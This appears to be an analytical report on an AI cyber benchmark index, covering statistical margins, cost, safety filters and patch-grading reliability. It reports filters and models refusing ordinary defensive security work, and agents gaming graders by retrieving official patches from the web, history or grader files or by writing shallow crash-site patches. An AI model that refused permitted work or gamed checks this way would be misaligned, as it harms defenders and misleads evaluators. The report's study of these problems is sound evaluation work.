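At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 8.6 percentage points either way on the 131 tasks of CyberGym-E2E-AA and about 8.9 on the 120 tasks of CWE-Bench-AA. A model that scores 50% on CyberGym-E2E-AA could therefore have a true pass rate from about 41% to 59%.

Combining the tests reduces the margin of error, because good luck on one may offset bad luck on another. With equal weights and the margins in the table, the margin on the whole index would be about 4.6 points. This is probably an underestimate, because the calculation treats the flaws in DeepsecBench as unrelated when they all come from one codebase.

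The gap between two models is less certain than either score, because both scores have some error. If the models had taken separate tests, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 points for CyberGym-E2E-AA and 6.6 for the index. A lead of three or four index points would then be weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

But the models take the same tests, which can make the comparison more precise. Suppose that model C completes 70 of the 131 tasks and model D completes 60, a gap of 7.6 points. If both complete the same 55 tasks, C alone completes 15 and D alone completes five. Only these 20 tasks help show which model is better, because the two models had the same result on all the others. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to five would happen about 4% of the time. The margin of error on the gap falls from 12 points to about 6.6, so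 C's lead is probably real.

Now suppose that the totals are unchanged, but there are 40 tasks that only C completes and 30 that only D completes. The margin is then back to about 12 points, and the lead could easily be luck. A buyer who can afford both models would benefit from having both, because together they would complete 100 tasks. Telling these two cases apart requires the results for each task, not just the totals on a leaderboard. Artificial Analysis could release such results even for the private tests by identifying the tasks only by number.

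Repeating the runs reduces a different kind of luck, since an agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on another. For example, a model might always complete 40% of the 131 tasks, never complete another 40%, and have an even chance on each of the rest. Running every task three times and averaging the results, as Artificial Analysis does for coding agents, would then reduce the margin only from 8.6 points to 8.0. Most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the test, and repeats can't reduce that. Repeats help more in measuring how well the model does on these particular tasks, where the margin would fall from about 3.8 points to 2.2.

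Some of the gaps in the original tests' results are large enough to trust by this standard. GPT-5.4's 22-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Berkeley tasks is far outside the margin, and would still be with only 131 tasks. When both had a $10 limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 by 5.9 points, which is just outside the margin of about 4.5 points for 920 tasks but would be well inside the larger margin for 131. GPT-5.4's 3.3-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 without a cost limit is too small to show which is better. The tests also used different harnesses, which may explain part of even the largest gap.

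On Vercel's test, GPT-5.6 Sol found 37 more of the known flaws than Kimi K3, more than the roughly 17 needed to show that it was better. Its lead of six over Claude Opus 5 is too small to show this. The test covers only one codebase, so even the larger gap doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is better on others.

Collinear's 47% for Fable 5 can't be assessed this way without the runner-up's score. The order of the two models would be in doubt if the runner-up had scored 40%, but not if it had scored 30%.

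### What cost per task leaves out

Artificial Analysis defines cost per task for coding agents as the average API cost, which is what a developer charges for using its model through software. For the Intelligence Index, it uses a weighted average of the cost in dollars. If the Cyber Index follows either practice, its cost figure includes only what the developer charges for using the model.

The average cost per task depends on what counts as a task. In CyberGym-E2E-AA, a task is one project. In DeepsecBench-AA, it could be one file or a scan of all the files. At Vercel's prices, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort costs about $1.12 per file or $55.98 per scan. With equal weights, counting each file as a task would add 37 cents to the average, while counting each scan as a task would add almost $19. Comparisons between models would remain reasonably reliable under either definition, but a buyer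 would need to know which one applies to use the average for budgeting.

A cheap model that often fails can be expensive once people have to check its work. Suppose one model produces a correct patch in half of its attempts at $4 each, and another does so in a quarter of its attempts at $1.50 each. In model fees alone, a correct patch costs an average of $8 from the first and $6 from the second. If an engineer also reviews every patch, good or bad, at $50 each, a correct patch costs $108 from the first model and $206 from the second. In this example, the stronger model is cheaper whenever a review costs more than $1, which is 36 seconds of work for an engineer paid $100 an hour.

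Mierczuk and colleagues concluded from their tests that AI-written security patches need oversight from skilled engineers who know the codebase. These engineers are expensive, and any given program has few of them.

Reviewing reports of flaws also takes time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the flaws reported under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with AI. Of 37,966 reported findings, 217 were marked as fixed by early November. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

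VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and is openly critical of the programme. Its count of fixes may be too low, since only 19% of the findings were public and some repairs may not yet have been recorded. But the gap between findings and fixes is still so wide that the price of finding a flaw can't be the main obstacle to fixing it. Another 1,654 findings were marked as duplicates. Somebody presumably had to read many of them to recognise them as duplicates, and no benchmark includes that time in its cost per task.

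The benchmarks also don't measure the cost of clearing a whole program of flaws, because an agent in CyberGym-E2E-AA can stop after finding and repairing one flaw, and CWE-Bench-AA directs the agent to one area of a project. Checking 40 areas of an application might cost 40 times as much as one CWE-Bench-AA task, and the agent would find nothing in many of those areas.

Code also changes, so a team has to keep scanning it. For a production codebase 100 times the size of Vercel's sample, a year of weekly scans would cost roughly $291,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort and $64,000 with Kimi K3. Monthly scans with GPT-5.6 Sol, the better model, would cost about $67,000 a year, nearly the same as weekly scans with Kimi K3. The weekly scans would catch a new flaw sooner, but only if Kimi K3 can find it. Scanning only changed files would cost less, but a change in one file can make an unchanged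 file unsafe.

Paxton-Fear (2026) writes in *The “Best” AI Model Is Getting Harder to Define* that the best model for application security also depends on data handling and deployment needs. These can rule out a model before its score or price is considered. For example, a bank that can't send its source code to an outside company has to choose among models it can run itself. It would pay for hardware and the staff to operate it, and the API prices on a leaderboard would be little help in estimating those costs.

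## What happens when a model refuses security work?

The owner of the invoicing program might ask a model to check whether customers can open each other's invoices. The program is open source, so a thief could send the same code with the same question. The answer would help the owner fix any flaw it found or help the thief exploit it, and the request doesn't show which of them is asking.

Some developers of leading models therefore block certain security requests, which also affects defenders. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* points out that a filter can detect a security task but not whether a defender sent it. In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that these restrictions hamper teams responding to a live attack, while the attackers face no such restrictions.

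Attackers who use the public version of a leading model meet the same filters as everyone else. They can avoid those filters by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but the best open-weight models are less capable than the leading proprietary ones. The filters therefore keep roughly that difference in ability from attackers, and also from defenders without an exemption. If open-weight models catch up, the filters will do less to hold back attackers but will still hinder defenders.

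### A model's refusal and a provider's block

A model may decline a request because its developer trained it to. A provider can also screen requests with a separate filter, called a classifier, before they reach the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, describes the classifiers used with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They checked each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, and flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead. Developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had set up Opus 4.8 as a fallback.

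Users can't always tell the two apart. exe.dev's *Sol cheats* shows the message that appeared when Fable stopped work on a new AI benchmark. It first says that the model declined to continue, but then explains that the request triggered Anthropic's restrictions on cyber content.

A provider can loosen a filter at any time, or lift it for approved customers, without changing the model. A refusal that comes from training stays with the model, even when a company downloads the weights and runs them itself. The Cyber Index's "safety blocks" can come from either filters or training.

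A block can also come halfway through a task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, some tasks switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through, and only a separate log recorded the change. A block halfway through CyberGym-E2E-AA could hurt a model's score, because an agent that has found a flaw but can't produce the crashing input gets no credit for a patch.

### How blocks change a score

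Artificial Analysis shows safety blocks separately from successes in the index's launch chart. The sources found for this report don't cover how a block affects the score, which models had the most blocks, or whether any ran with vetted access. The separate category suggests that a blocked task earns no credit, but a different scoring rule could change the ranking.

Suppose a model attempts a test of 100 tasks, solves 60 and is blocked on 20. There are at least three ways to score it:

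| Treatment of the 20 blocked tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Send them to a fallback model, which solves 8 | 68 / 100 | 68% |

The 60% figure is the relevant one for a buyer who will use the public version with its usual restrictions. The 75% figure is more useful to a buyer who expects to get the restrictions lifted, but it is a fair estimate only if the blocked tasks are about as hard as the others. Without the filter, the model could have solved anywhere from 60 to 80 of the 100 tasks. The 68% figure is the relevant one for a team that sets up the same fallback.

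A rival that solves 65 tasks with no blocks would beat this model under the first rule and lose under the other two. Comparing the rival's 65% with the model's 75% isn't quite fair because the rival also had to attempt the 20 tasks the filter removed. A better test of skill would compare the two on the 80 tasks they both attempted.

Vals AI published Fable 5's results both with the fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Refusals of security work would affect the Cyber Index more, since all of its tests involve such work. If a model scored 50 on each test and a filter blocked all of CyberGym-E2E-AA, an equally weighted index would fall from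 50 to 33.

With fallbacks, a benchmark can also credit one model with another's work. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *交白卷也排第一？* (2026) that Fable 5 came first on ProgramBench after refusing all 200 tasks. ProgramBench asks a model to reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled form, a task that may have looked like an attacker's work. Opus 4.8 presumably produced the answers that earned Fable 5 first place.

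Artificial Analysis has counted answers from a fallback model in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. When it evaluated Fable 5 in June, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered roughly 8% of the tasks, and those answers counted towards Fable 5's published score. In September, Artificial Analysis still labelled its results for Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1 "with fallback". If the Cyber Index also counts fallback answers, a Fable model's score will partly reflect the fallback model's performance.

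### Claude Fable 5, from June to September

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the company also released the same model with fewer safeguards as a new version of Mythos. On CyberGym, the older Berkeley test, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Fable 5 with its safeguards scored zero, according to Anthropic's figures as given by Box.

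Security specialists soon complained that the filter was too broad. SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. Another researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. A practitioner quoted by the trade publication SecurityBrief found that routine terms such as "CVE" and "impact analysis" often did too.

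Anthropic said fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but as Box notes, security teams aren't typical users. If security work made up 3% of all sessions, the filter could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall rate could still be below 5%.

The filter did let some defensive work through. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* reports that the model attempted all 200 of the company's vulnerability-fixing tasks in June without a safety refusal. Only 19.0% of its solutions passed the security tests, but the filter didn't cause the low score.

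Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after its launch and brought it back in July with an additional cyber classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the company didn't expect the safeguards to block all low-risk defensive work. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* measured the effect on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test. Fable 5's score fell by about ten points to 54.8%, even though Opus 4.8 took over the blocked prompts. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell by only two points on tasks that involve connecting systems.

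Vercel published DeepsecBench later that month without Fable 5 because, Ubl and Dodds wrote, the model "declines security work, including defensive tasks". Five weeks later, Fable 5 led Collinear AI's CWE-bench. Collinear AI didn't mention refusals, fallbacks or vetted access in its announcement, so readers have to infer the reason for the difference.

The most likely reason is that the tests involve different work. Vercel's test is an open-ended search for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's filter was designed to catch, while Collinear's involves a repair in a described area. Collinear's test is closer to the Endor Labs tasks, which Fable 5 accepted, but the Endor Labs run predates the stricter July filter, so it isn't conclusive. The wording of a task may also matter. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) found that Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task that read like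 a report from a penetration test, an authorised attack meant to expose weaknesses.

Fallback answers from Opus 4.8 may account for part of Fable 5's winning score on Collinear's test, but probably not most of it. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, while Opus 4.8 scored only 6.91 on Vercel's test, far behind GPT-5.6 Sol. If Vercel had tested Fable 5 with the fallback and the filter had caught everything, Fable 5 would have scored close to 6.91 as well.

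Collinear might also have had vetted access. Its announcement names Fable 5, and a mix-up with Fable 5.1 is less likely because that model came out only a day before the announcement.

Anthropic loosened the restrictions in Fable 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September. Logan Kelly writes on the blog of the software vendor Waxell that the new model is allowed to identify vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them, and that the filter still redirects some work that could help either attackers or defenders. He also quotes Anthropic's estimate that the cyber safeguards would interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often per session. That is an average over all users, so a security team's experience could be quite different. In Kryukov and Petrov's test, Fable 5.1 read the same penetration-test report and fixed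 every finding.

The remaining restrictions are partly deliberate. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyber tasks, and the filter will still block some harmless requests. It expects fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch, but more blocks than users of Claude Opus 5 see.

Fable 5.1 was therefore available, and allowed to look for flaws, more than three weeks before the Cyber Index launched. Of the index's three tests, CyberGym-E2E-AA seems the most likely to trigger the rule against exploits. Artificial Analysis doesn't regard a crashing input as an exploit, but Anthropic's filter may classify it as one.

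### What the Safety Index measures

The Safety Index may not show which models refuse too much. In its December announcement, Artificial Analysis explains that it counts harmless requests towards the score because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first, but that it gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. It also distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model.

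The Safety Index covers offensive cyber requests, but version 1 deliberately includes only harmful requests with no legitimate use. A request to write ransomware would qualify, but the invoice owner's question would not, because whether to answer it depends on who is asking. A model could therefore score well on the Safety Index and still refuse to help a security engineer. A broader filter could even raise a model's Safety Index score while lowering its Cyber Index score, since it may catch more attacks but also block more of the Cyber Index's tasks.

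For the Safety Index, Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without a safety classifier. If it does the same for the Cyber Index, only the proprietary models face a provider's filter. The open-weight results would then reflect what a company gets when it hosts the model itself, but not when it uses the model through a provider that adds a filter.

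### Access for vetted defenders

Some developers relax their restrictions for users they have vetted. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic through its Cyber Verification Program. Mierczuk and colleagues tested AI-written patches using ChatGPT 5.5 under OpenAI's programme and Claude Opus 4.8 under Anthropic's. They say so in the first paragraph of their paper, so readers know the results describe the models with relaxed restrictions.

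Anthropic is stricter with its Mythos models and offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, though anyone can use Fable 5.1. Collinear also tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which appears from its name to be a version made for security work. A score for such a model, or for an ordinary model under a vetted programme, is of little use to a buyer who can't get the same access.

The safety blocks in the Cyber Index suggest that Artificial Analysis tested at least some models with their ordinary restrictions, since vetted access should have removed many of the blocks. Scores from those tests would suit most buyers, who start with public access. Security teams in a vetted access programme would learn more from a second score under that access. Publishing both would also show how much a model's filter lowers its score.

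Evaluators have to accept a developer's terms too. Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations under that condition because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The same problem applies to Collinear's and Vercel's private tests. Axios reports that the September release came with new enterprise safeguards, which Anthropic says can protect data as effectively as not keeping it.

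A volunteer who maintains a small library may find it harder to pass vetting than a bank with a security department. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes giving more people the model's results without direct access to the model. A user would receive a patch or a security alert but couldn't steer the model towards an attack. Anthropic considers this much less risky, and it probably is, because an attacker would get neither an exploit nor a chance to ask for one. But a patch for open-source code shows where the flaw is, and anyone who receives it before the maintainers release a fix could use it to work out an attack.

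## Does a patch that passes the tests fix the vulnerability?

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) uses a bug in the programming language PHP to show how a bad patch can pass the same tests as a good one. PHP's range() function lists the values between two endpoints. The bug made PHP crash when one endpoint was a decimal number and the other was an array.

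PHP gives each type of value a code number, and range() added the codes of its two endpoints to decide whether both were text. Text has the code 6, so two text endpoints add up to 12. But a decimal number (5) and an array (7) also add up to 12, so PHP treated them both as text and crashed when it tried to read them.

PHP's developers fixed the logic by checking each code separately. Another patch, from an automated repair tool, left the addition in place and made range() stop with an error if either endpoint was not text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP deliberately accepts some mixtures of numbers and text. For example, range(9.9, '0') should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, but with the automated patch it produces an error. The developers added a test for this call along with their fix, and the automated patch fails it.

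Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw. That seems too strong for this example, because the second patch stops PHP from crashing, and the owner of a website under attack might accept an error in a few rare calls until a better patch arrived. The criticism is fairer when a patch leaves the flaw open to attack.

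### Patching where the program crashes

That happened in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language that translates a program into simple instructions and then runs them. If a call passes 15 or more values, the translation step should pack them into an array. Because of a wrong limit in the code, it sometimes didn't pack them when there were exactly 15. The next step was written to take an array, so it read the wrong part of memory and crashed.

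The developers corrected the limit. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's patch that instead added a check at the point of the crash. This stopped the reported crash, but similar calls could still cause a crash elsewhere. If the first of the 15 values was an array, mruby would continue with the wrong values and give no warning.

Agents are prone to this mistake because a crash report lists the functions that were running when the program stopped, and the original error may be elsewhere. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 repair tasks. 81% of its patches changed a function named in the crash report. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed code outside the functions in the report, but in 64% of those the agent changed a function from the report and passed the tests.

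Shen and colleagues built the 213 tasks in *PatchBench* from flaws of this harder kind in 32 C and C++ projects. They moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code so that an agent couldn't simply reproduce a published patch. They also checked by hand that each reference patch removed the cause of the flaw.

To pass, an agent's patch has to stop the original crash and any related crashes that the researchers found by fuzzing. It also has to produce the same output as the reference patch on harmless inputs and pass the project's own tests. These are some of the results, in percentages of tasks:

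| Model and harness | Original crash stopped | Related crashes also stopped | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenHands | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 45.3 |

On average, checking only whether a patch stopped the original crash inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. It also changed the ranking, because GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved GPT-5.6 Sol's result in Codex by only about two points.

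GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the stricter checks. In 41 of them, it had added a narrow check to the code near the crash. In a failed patch for nDPI, a program that analyses network traffic, another agent stopped an overflow by removing the whole feature that extracted details of encrypted connections.

The figure of 1.83 shouldn't be applied to patching in general, because Shen and colleagues chose only flaws that are fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes. These were fewer than a third of the tasks in SEC-bench. A benchmark that also runs a project's own tests, as CyberGym-E2E-AA does, would reject some of the bad patches. But even the strict checks let some bad patches through. The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed and found that 7.1% left part of the cause in place.

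### How often patches fail stricter checks

Le and colleagues at Northwestern University collected 112 bugs from 84 C/C++, Go and Rust projects to cover a broader mix of flaws. They chose only bugs for which the project's developers had added or revised a test along with the fix. They then ran three generations of Anthropic's Claude models in the same harness.

| Model | Crash stopped | Existing tests passed | Maintainers' tests for the fix passed |
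|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' tests for the fix, although nearly every patch passed the existing tests.

In Le and colleagues' results, the number of bugs with a stopped crash rose by 14 from the oldest model to the newest, while the number that passed the maintainers' tests rose by 19. This contradicts their claim that the pass rate on the maintainers' tests improved much more slowly than the rate of stopping crashes. Newer models were therefore getting better at real repairs, although a large gap remained. Models released since then may have narrowed it further.

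*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping team, found a similar gap. It tested three repair systems on 209 flaws in 20 projects. More than 40% of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the existing tests failed the tests that developers had added with their own repair. Of the patches that passed all these checks, more than 70% had the same effect as the developers' patches.

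A patch that fails a maintainer's test isn't always bad, because the test may demand one particular solution. The tests in *PatchEval* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, were revised in July 2026 after some were found to reject valid repairs. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives tests that are too narrow or too wide as one reason for abandoning that coding benchmark. Le and colleagues therefore treat their stricter pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality.

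FLAWED, a study by Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password, reports the lowest success rate. It used six serious flaws that became public between March and May 2026, including "Copy Fail" in the Linux kernel and others in Google Chrome and the mail server Exim. The flaws were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, and fixing each one required changes in several places.

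1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports on 6,480 attempts by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch vulnerabilities. Of the patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. According to TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*, most of this last group failed to block at least one way to exploit the flaw. Only about 4.5% of all the patches added a new vulnerability.

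Some prompts included deliberately wrong information about the cause or the repair. The rate of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. The 31% rate is more relevant to a team that investigates a flaw before asking for a patch.

The study includes thousands of attempts but only six flaws, and the success rate varied widely from flaw to flaw. If Mierczuk and colleagues had added a seventh flaw that the models always fixed, the average would have risen from 26% to about 37%. They also chose flaws with complex repairs, and critics told 1Password that the study's constraints may have held the models back. The results are good evidence that these models often fail at difficult repairs, but they give little indication of how often the models fail at ordinary ones.

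More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile. For example, Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, passed text from users to a component that could run it as commands. Both models' patches often filtered out certain characters before the text reached that component. An attacker may find a dangerous input that the filter doesn't recognise, so a better repair would replace the component with a restricted one.

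### What the agent can see

A patch can also pass because the agent found the answer. Le and colleagues describe three such cases, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

In the first case, the agent had web access. After it read the description of a flaw in a Go package called xz, its first four actions were online lookups, and the fourth retrieved the official patch. In the second, the researchers had left the project's full change history in the agent's workspace. The description mentioned an earlier, related bug, so the agent looked up the fix for that bug and copied it almost line for line. In the third, the agent could read the grader's files, one of which showed where to find the official patch. The agent's changes were identical to that patch.

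A sensible engineer would look through a project's history, so the fault in the second case lies with the test. Turning off web search isn't enough to prevent these problems, because an agent that can run commands may still download files. Mierczuk and colleagues used a separate check to find attempts in which a model had looked for the official patch, and excluded 400 of them, or about 6%.

An agent may also remember a patch from training. On SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues classed 25% of agents' patches as probably memorised because they closely resembled the developers' own. The figure was 11% when the same models had no tools and saw only the relevant code. The researchers suggest that working in the full project helps a model recall the patch. But it also helps a model understand the flaw, and two people who understand a missing length check will often write nearly the same line. The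 25% is therefore better treated as a warning about the benchmark than as a measure of memorisation.

Harmless information can also change a score. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped rose from 72% to 92%. That is a difference of only five bugs out of 25, and the model was run only once with the instructions and once without, so chance may explain part of it. The gain across all three languages was under four points. In C and C++, only two more patches passed the maintainers' tests. Two benchmarks could therefore report quite different scores for the same model, mainly because one explains how to build the software.

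Mistakes in the test can also make a good patch fail. One agent correctly fixed a flaw in the web framework Fiber and, as instructed, added its own test. The maintainers' test changed the same file, so the grader couldn't install the maintainers' version and recorded a failure. In one full run, such clashes affected up to about 32% of the bugs. Le and colleagues now restore the original test files before grading, and they recommend reporting these errors separately from bad patches.

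They also reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets. Three, including SEC-bench, judged a patch only by whether one input still crashed the program. Five were designed for AI agents or widely used with them, and each of those five had at least one of the nine problems the researchers looked for. None of the 13 blocked internet access at the network level. The review didn't cover the Cyber Index's three tests.

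*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) draws on the findings to recommend questions for buyers to ask vendors of AI repair tools. Buyers can ask whether the score includes maintainers' tests, whether the agent had internet access or the project's history, what the agent was told about building the code, and how the test counted timeouts and other errors. The same questions apply to the Cyber Index.

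### How the index checks patches

A patch passes CyberGym-E2E-AA if it stops the crash the agent produced and the developers' tests still pass. *CyberGym-E2E* acknowledges that this check lets through a few shallow patches, like the one for mruby.

The original instructions may encourage shallow patches. They tell the agent to fix the root cause, but also to make "a minimal fix (bounds check, NULL check, size validation)". Such a check is the right repair for many memory errors, but shallow patches usually take the same form.

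The developers' tests come from the repaired version of each project, so they could include a test added with the repair, but the Berkeley team's selection process doesn't require one. At least half of the official patches change only one file. Unless the team left test files out of that count, many of the repairs probably came without a new test.

The results suggest that the developers' tests often miss the recorded flaw, even if some of them came with the official repair. In about 400 of the 920 tasks, GPT-5.4's patch passed those tests although the recorded crash still happened.

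Passing the developers' tests mainly shows that a patch hasn't broken the features those tests cover. It is weak evidence that the agent has fixed anything, even when the patch repairs another flaw well. The evidence for the repair comes from one crashing input, which the agent chose.

If one in ten of a model's successes were shallow, a CyberGym-E2E-AA score of 60 should be 54. With equal weights, that would lower the model's index score by two points. The ranking would change only if some models wrote more shallow patches than others, as *PatchBench* suggests they do.

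The instructions also forbid the agent to use the internet, but an agent could ignore them. Vals AI moved a similar test, *CyberBench* (2026), to offline environments and a stricter grader in its latest version, and reran the tests. Buyers should check whether Artificial Analysis also runs its test offline.

CWE-Bench-AA guards better against partial repairs, since stopping the known attack wasn't enough in Collinear AI's token-revocation task. The benchmark's rule against breaking legitimate behaviour should also catch mistakes like the one in the second PHP patch.

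How well this works depends on the hidden tests. In the invoicing program, a patch that locks out the accountant fails only if one of the tests logs in as an accountant. The tests could also reject a sound patch that Collinear's engineers hadn't thought of. Outsiders can't check for either problem.

DeepsecBench-AA doesn't grade patches, so none of this affects its score.

### Better ways to check a patch

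Automatic grading saves time and applies the same standard to every model. The 11 agents in *PatchBench* attempted 213 tasks each, or 2,343 in total. At half an hour per patch, one engineer would need more than half a year to read all the patches. Two engineers may also disagree about the same patch.

Testing a patch by running the program also means that a sound repair can pass even if it differs from the official one. In Vals AI's example from OpenSC, a set of smart card tools, three models passed with a small change to one file, although the maintainers had changed two other files. But Vals AI also notes that the official repair often enforces a broader rule than a local patch does.

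Testing each patch against more inputs would be an improvement. Shen and colleagues ran a fuzzer for ten minutes from each original crash, which typically produced 33 new inputs that triggered the same flaw. Artificial Analysis could do the same with the crashing input that an agent submits to CyberGym-E2E-AA, but it would have to discard crashes with a different cause, which is harder without a correct patch for comparison.

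Graders can also compare how repaired programs behave on harmless inputs. Meta (2025) combined this comparison with fuzzing in AutoPatchBench, but that benchmark compares the programs' internal state, which can differ between correct patches that produce the same result. *PatchBench* compares the final output. Without this check, its average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none had properly fixed the flaw.

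Maintainers' tests work well when the agent has to repair a known flaw. *CVE-Bench*, the set of 20 Python flaws, bases its security tests on the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers' tests are less suitable for CyberGym-E2E-AA, because an agent that repaired a different flaw would fail a test written for the recorded one. The grader could use them only for agents that stop the recorded crash.

The Berkeley researchers suggest adding an AI judge to assess patches that pass the tests. A judge could detect when an agent has only added a check at the point of the crash, but it would also make errors. Mierczuk and colleagues had both models grade every patch and averaged the grades, because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. It would be safer to use a judge to choose patches for an engineer to read than to include its grades in the score.

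Anthropic told 1Password that checks on AI-written patches should rely on running the code instead of just inspecting it, and that experts should still make the final decision. Artificial Analysis could have people review the leading models' patches and publish the share of shallow ones beside each score. If a model passed half of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E-AA, reviewers would have about 65 patches to read, which would take about 33 hours at half an hour each.

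## What security work does the index leave out?

The Cyber Index covers finding and fixing vulnerabilities when the source code is available. Artificial Analysis plans to add other work, including writing new code and incident response (investigating and cleaning up after a break-in). As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have added a test of either.

Suppose a thief noticed the missing check in the invoicing program before its owner did and spent a night downloading other customers' invoices. A perfect patch the next morning would stop the downloads, but the owner wouldn't learn from it that a theft had happened or whose invoices the thief has. The patch also wouldn't remove anything the thief had left on the server.

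### Finding an attack in the logs

A web server usually keeps a log of the requests it receives. Each of the thief's requests looks like a customer opening an invoice, but together they are suspicious because one account opened thousands of invoices in numerical order. Threat hunting means searching logs for such patterns without an alarm to start from.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested threat hunting on Windows logs. It used recordings of 106 real attack procedures, with the times and names changed. Each agent got a database of 75,000 to 135,000 log records, with no hint about where to look, and had to submit the exact time of every malicious event it found.

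To pass, a model has to find at least half of the malicious events for every "tactic", MITRE's term for an attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting in or collecting passwords. None of the five models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold on 5 of 13 tactics, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it on none. On average, Opus 4.6 found only 3.8% of the malicious events.

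Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which released the benchmark and sells AI agents for threat hunting. In a larger comparison of 11 models, the company reported that Opus 4.6 found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that the same model found 4.49% of all malicious events. These figures can both be right because some tactics leave far more traces than others. If an agent finds 9 of 10 events for one tactic and 10 of 1,000 for another, its average per tactic is 45.5%, but it has found less than 2% of all events.

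The higher figure matters more to a team that wants to know whether it is under attack, since one clear trace is enough to start an investigation. Simbian considers the stricter pass bar the minimum for an agent working without supervision. That is reasonable, because an agent that misses a whole stage of an attack may leave the attacker a way back in.

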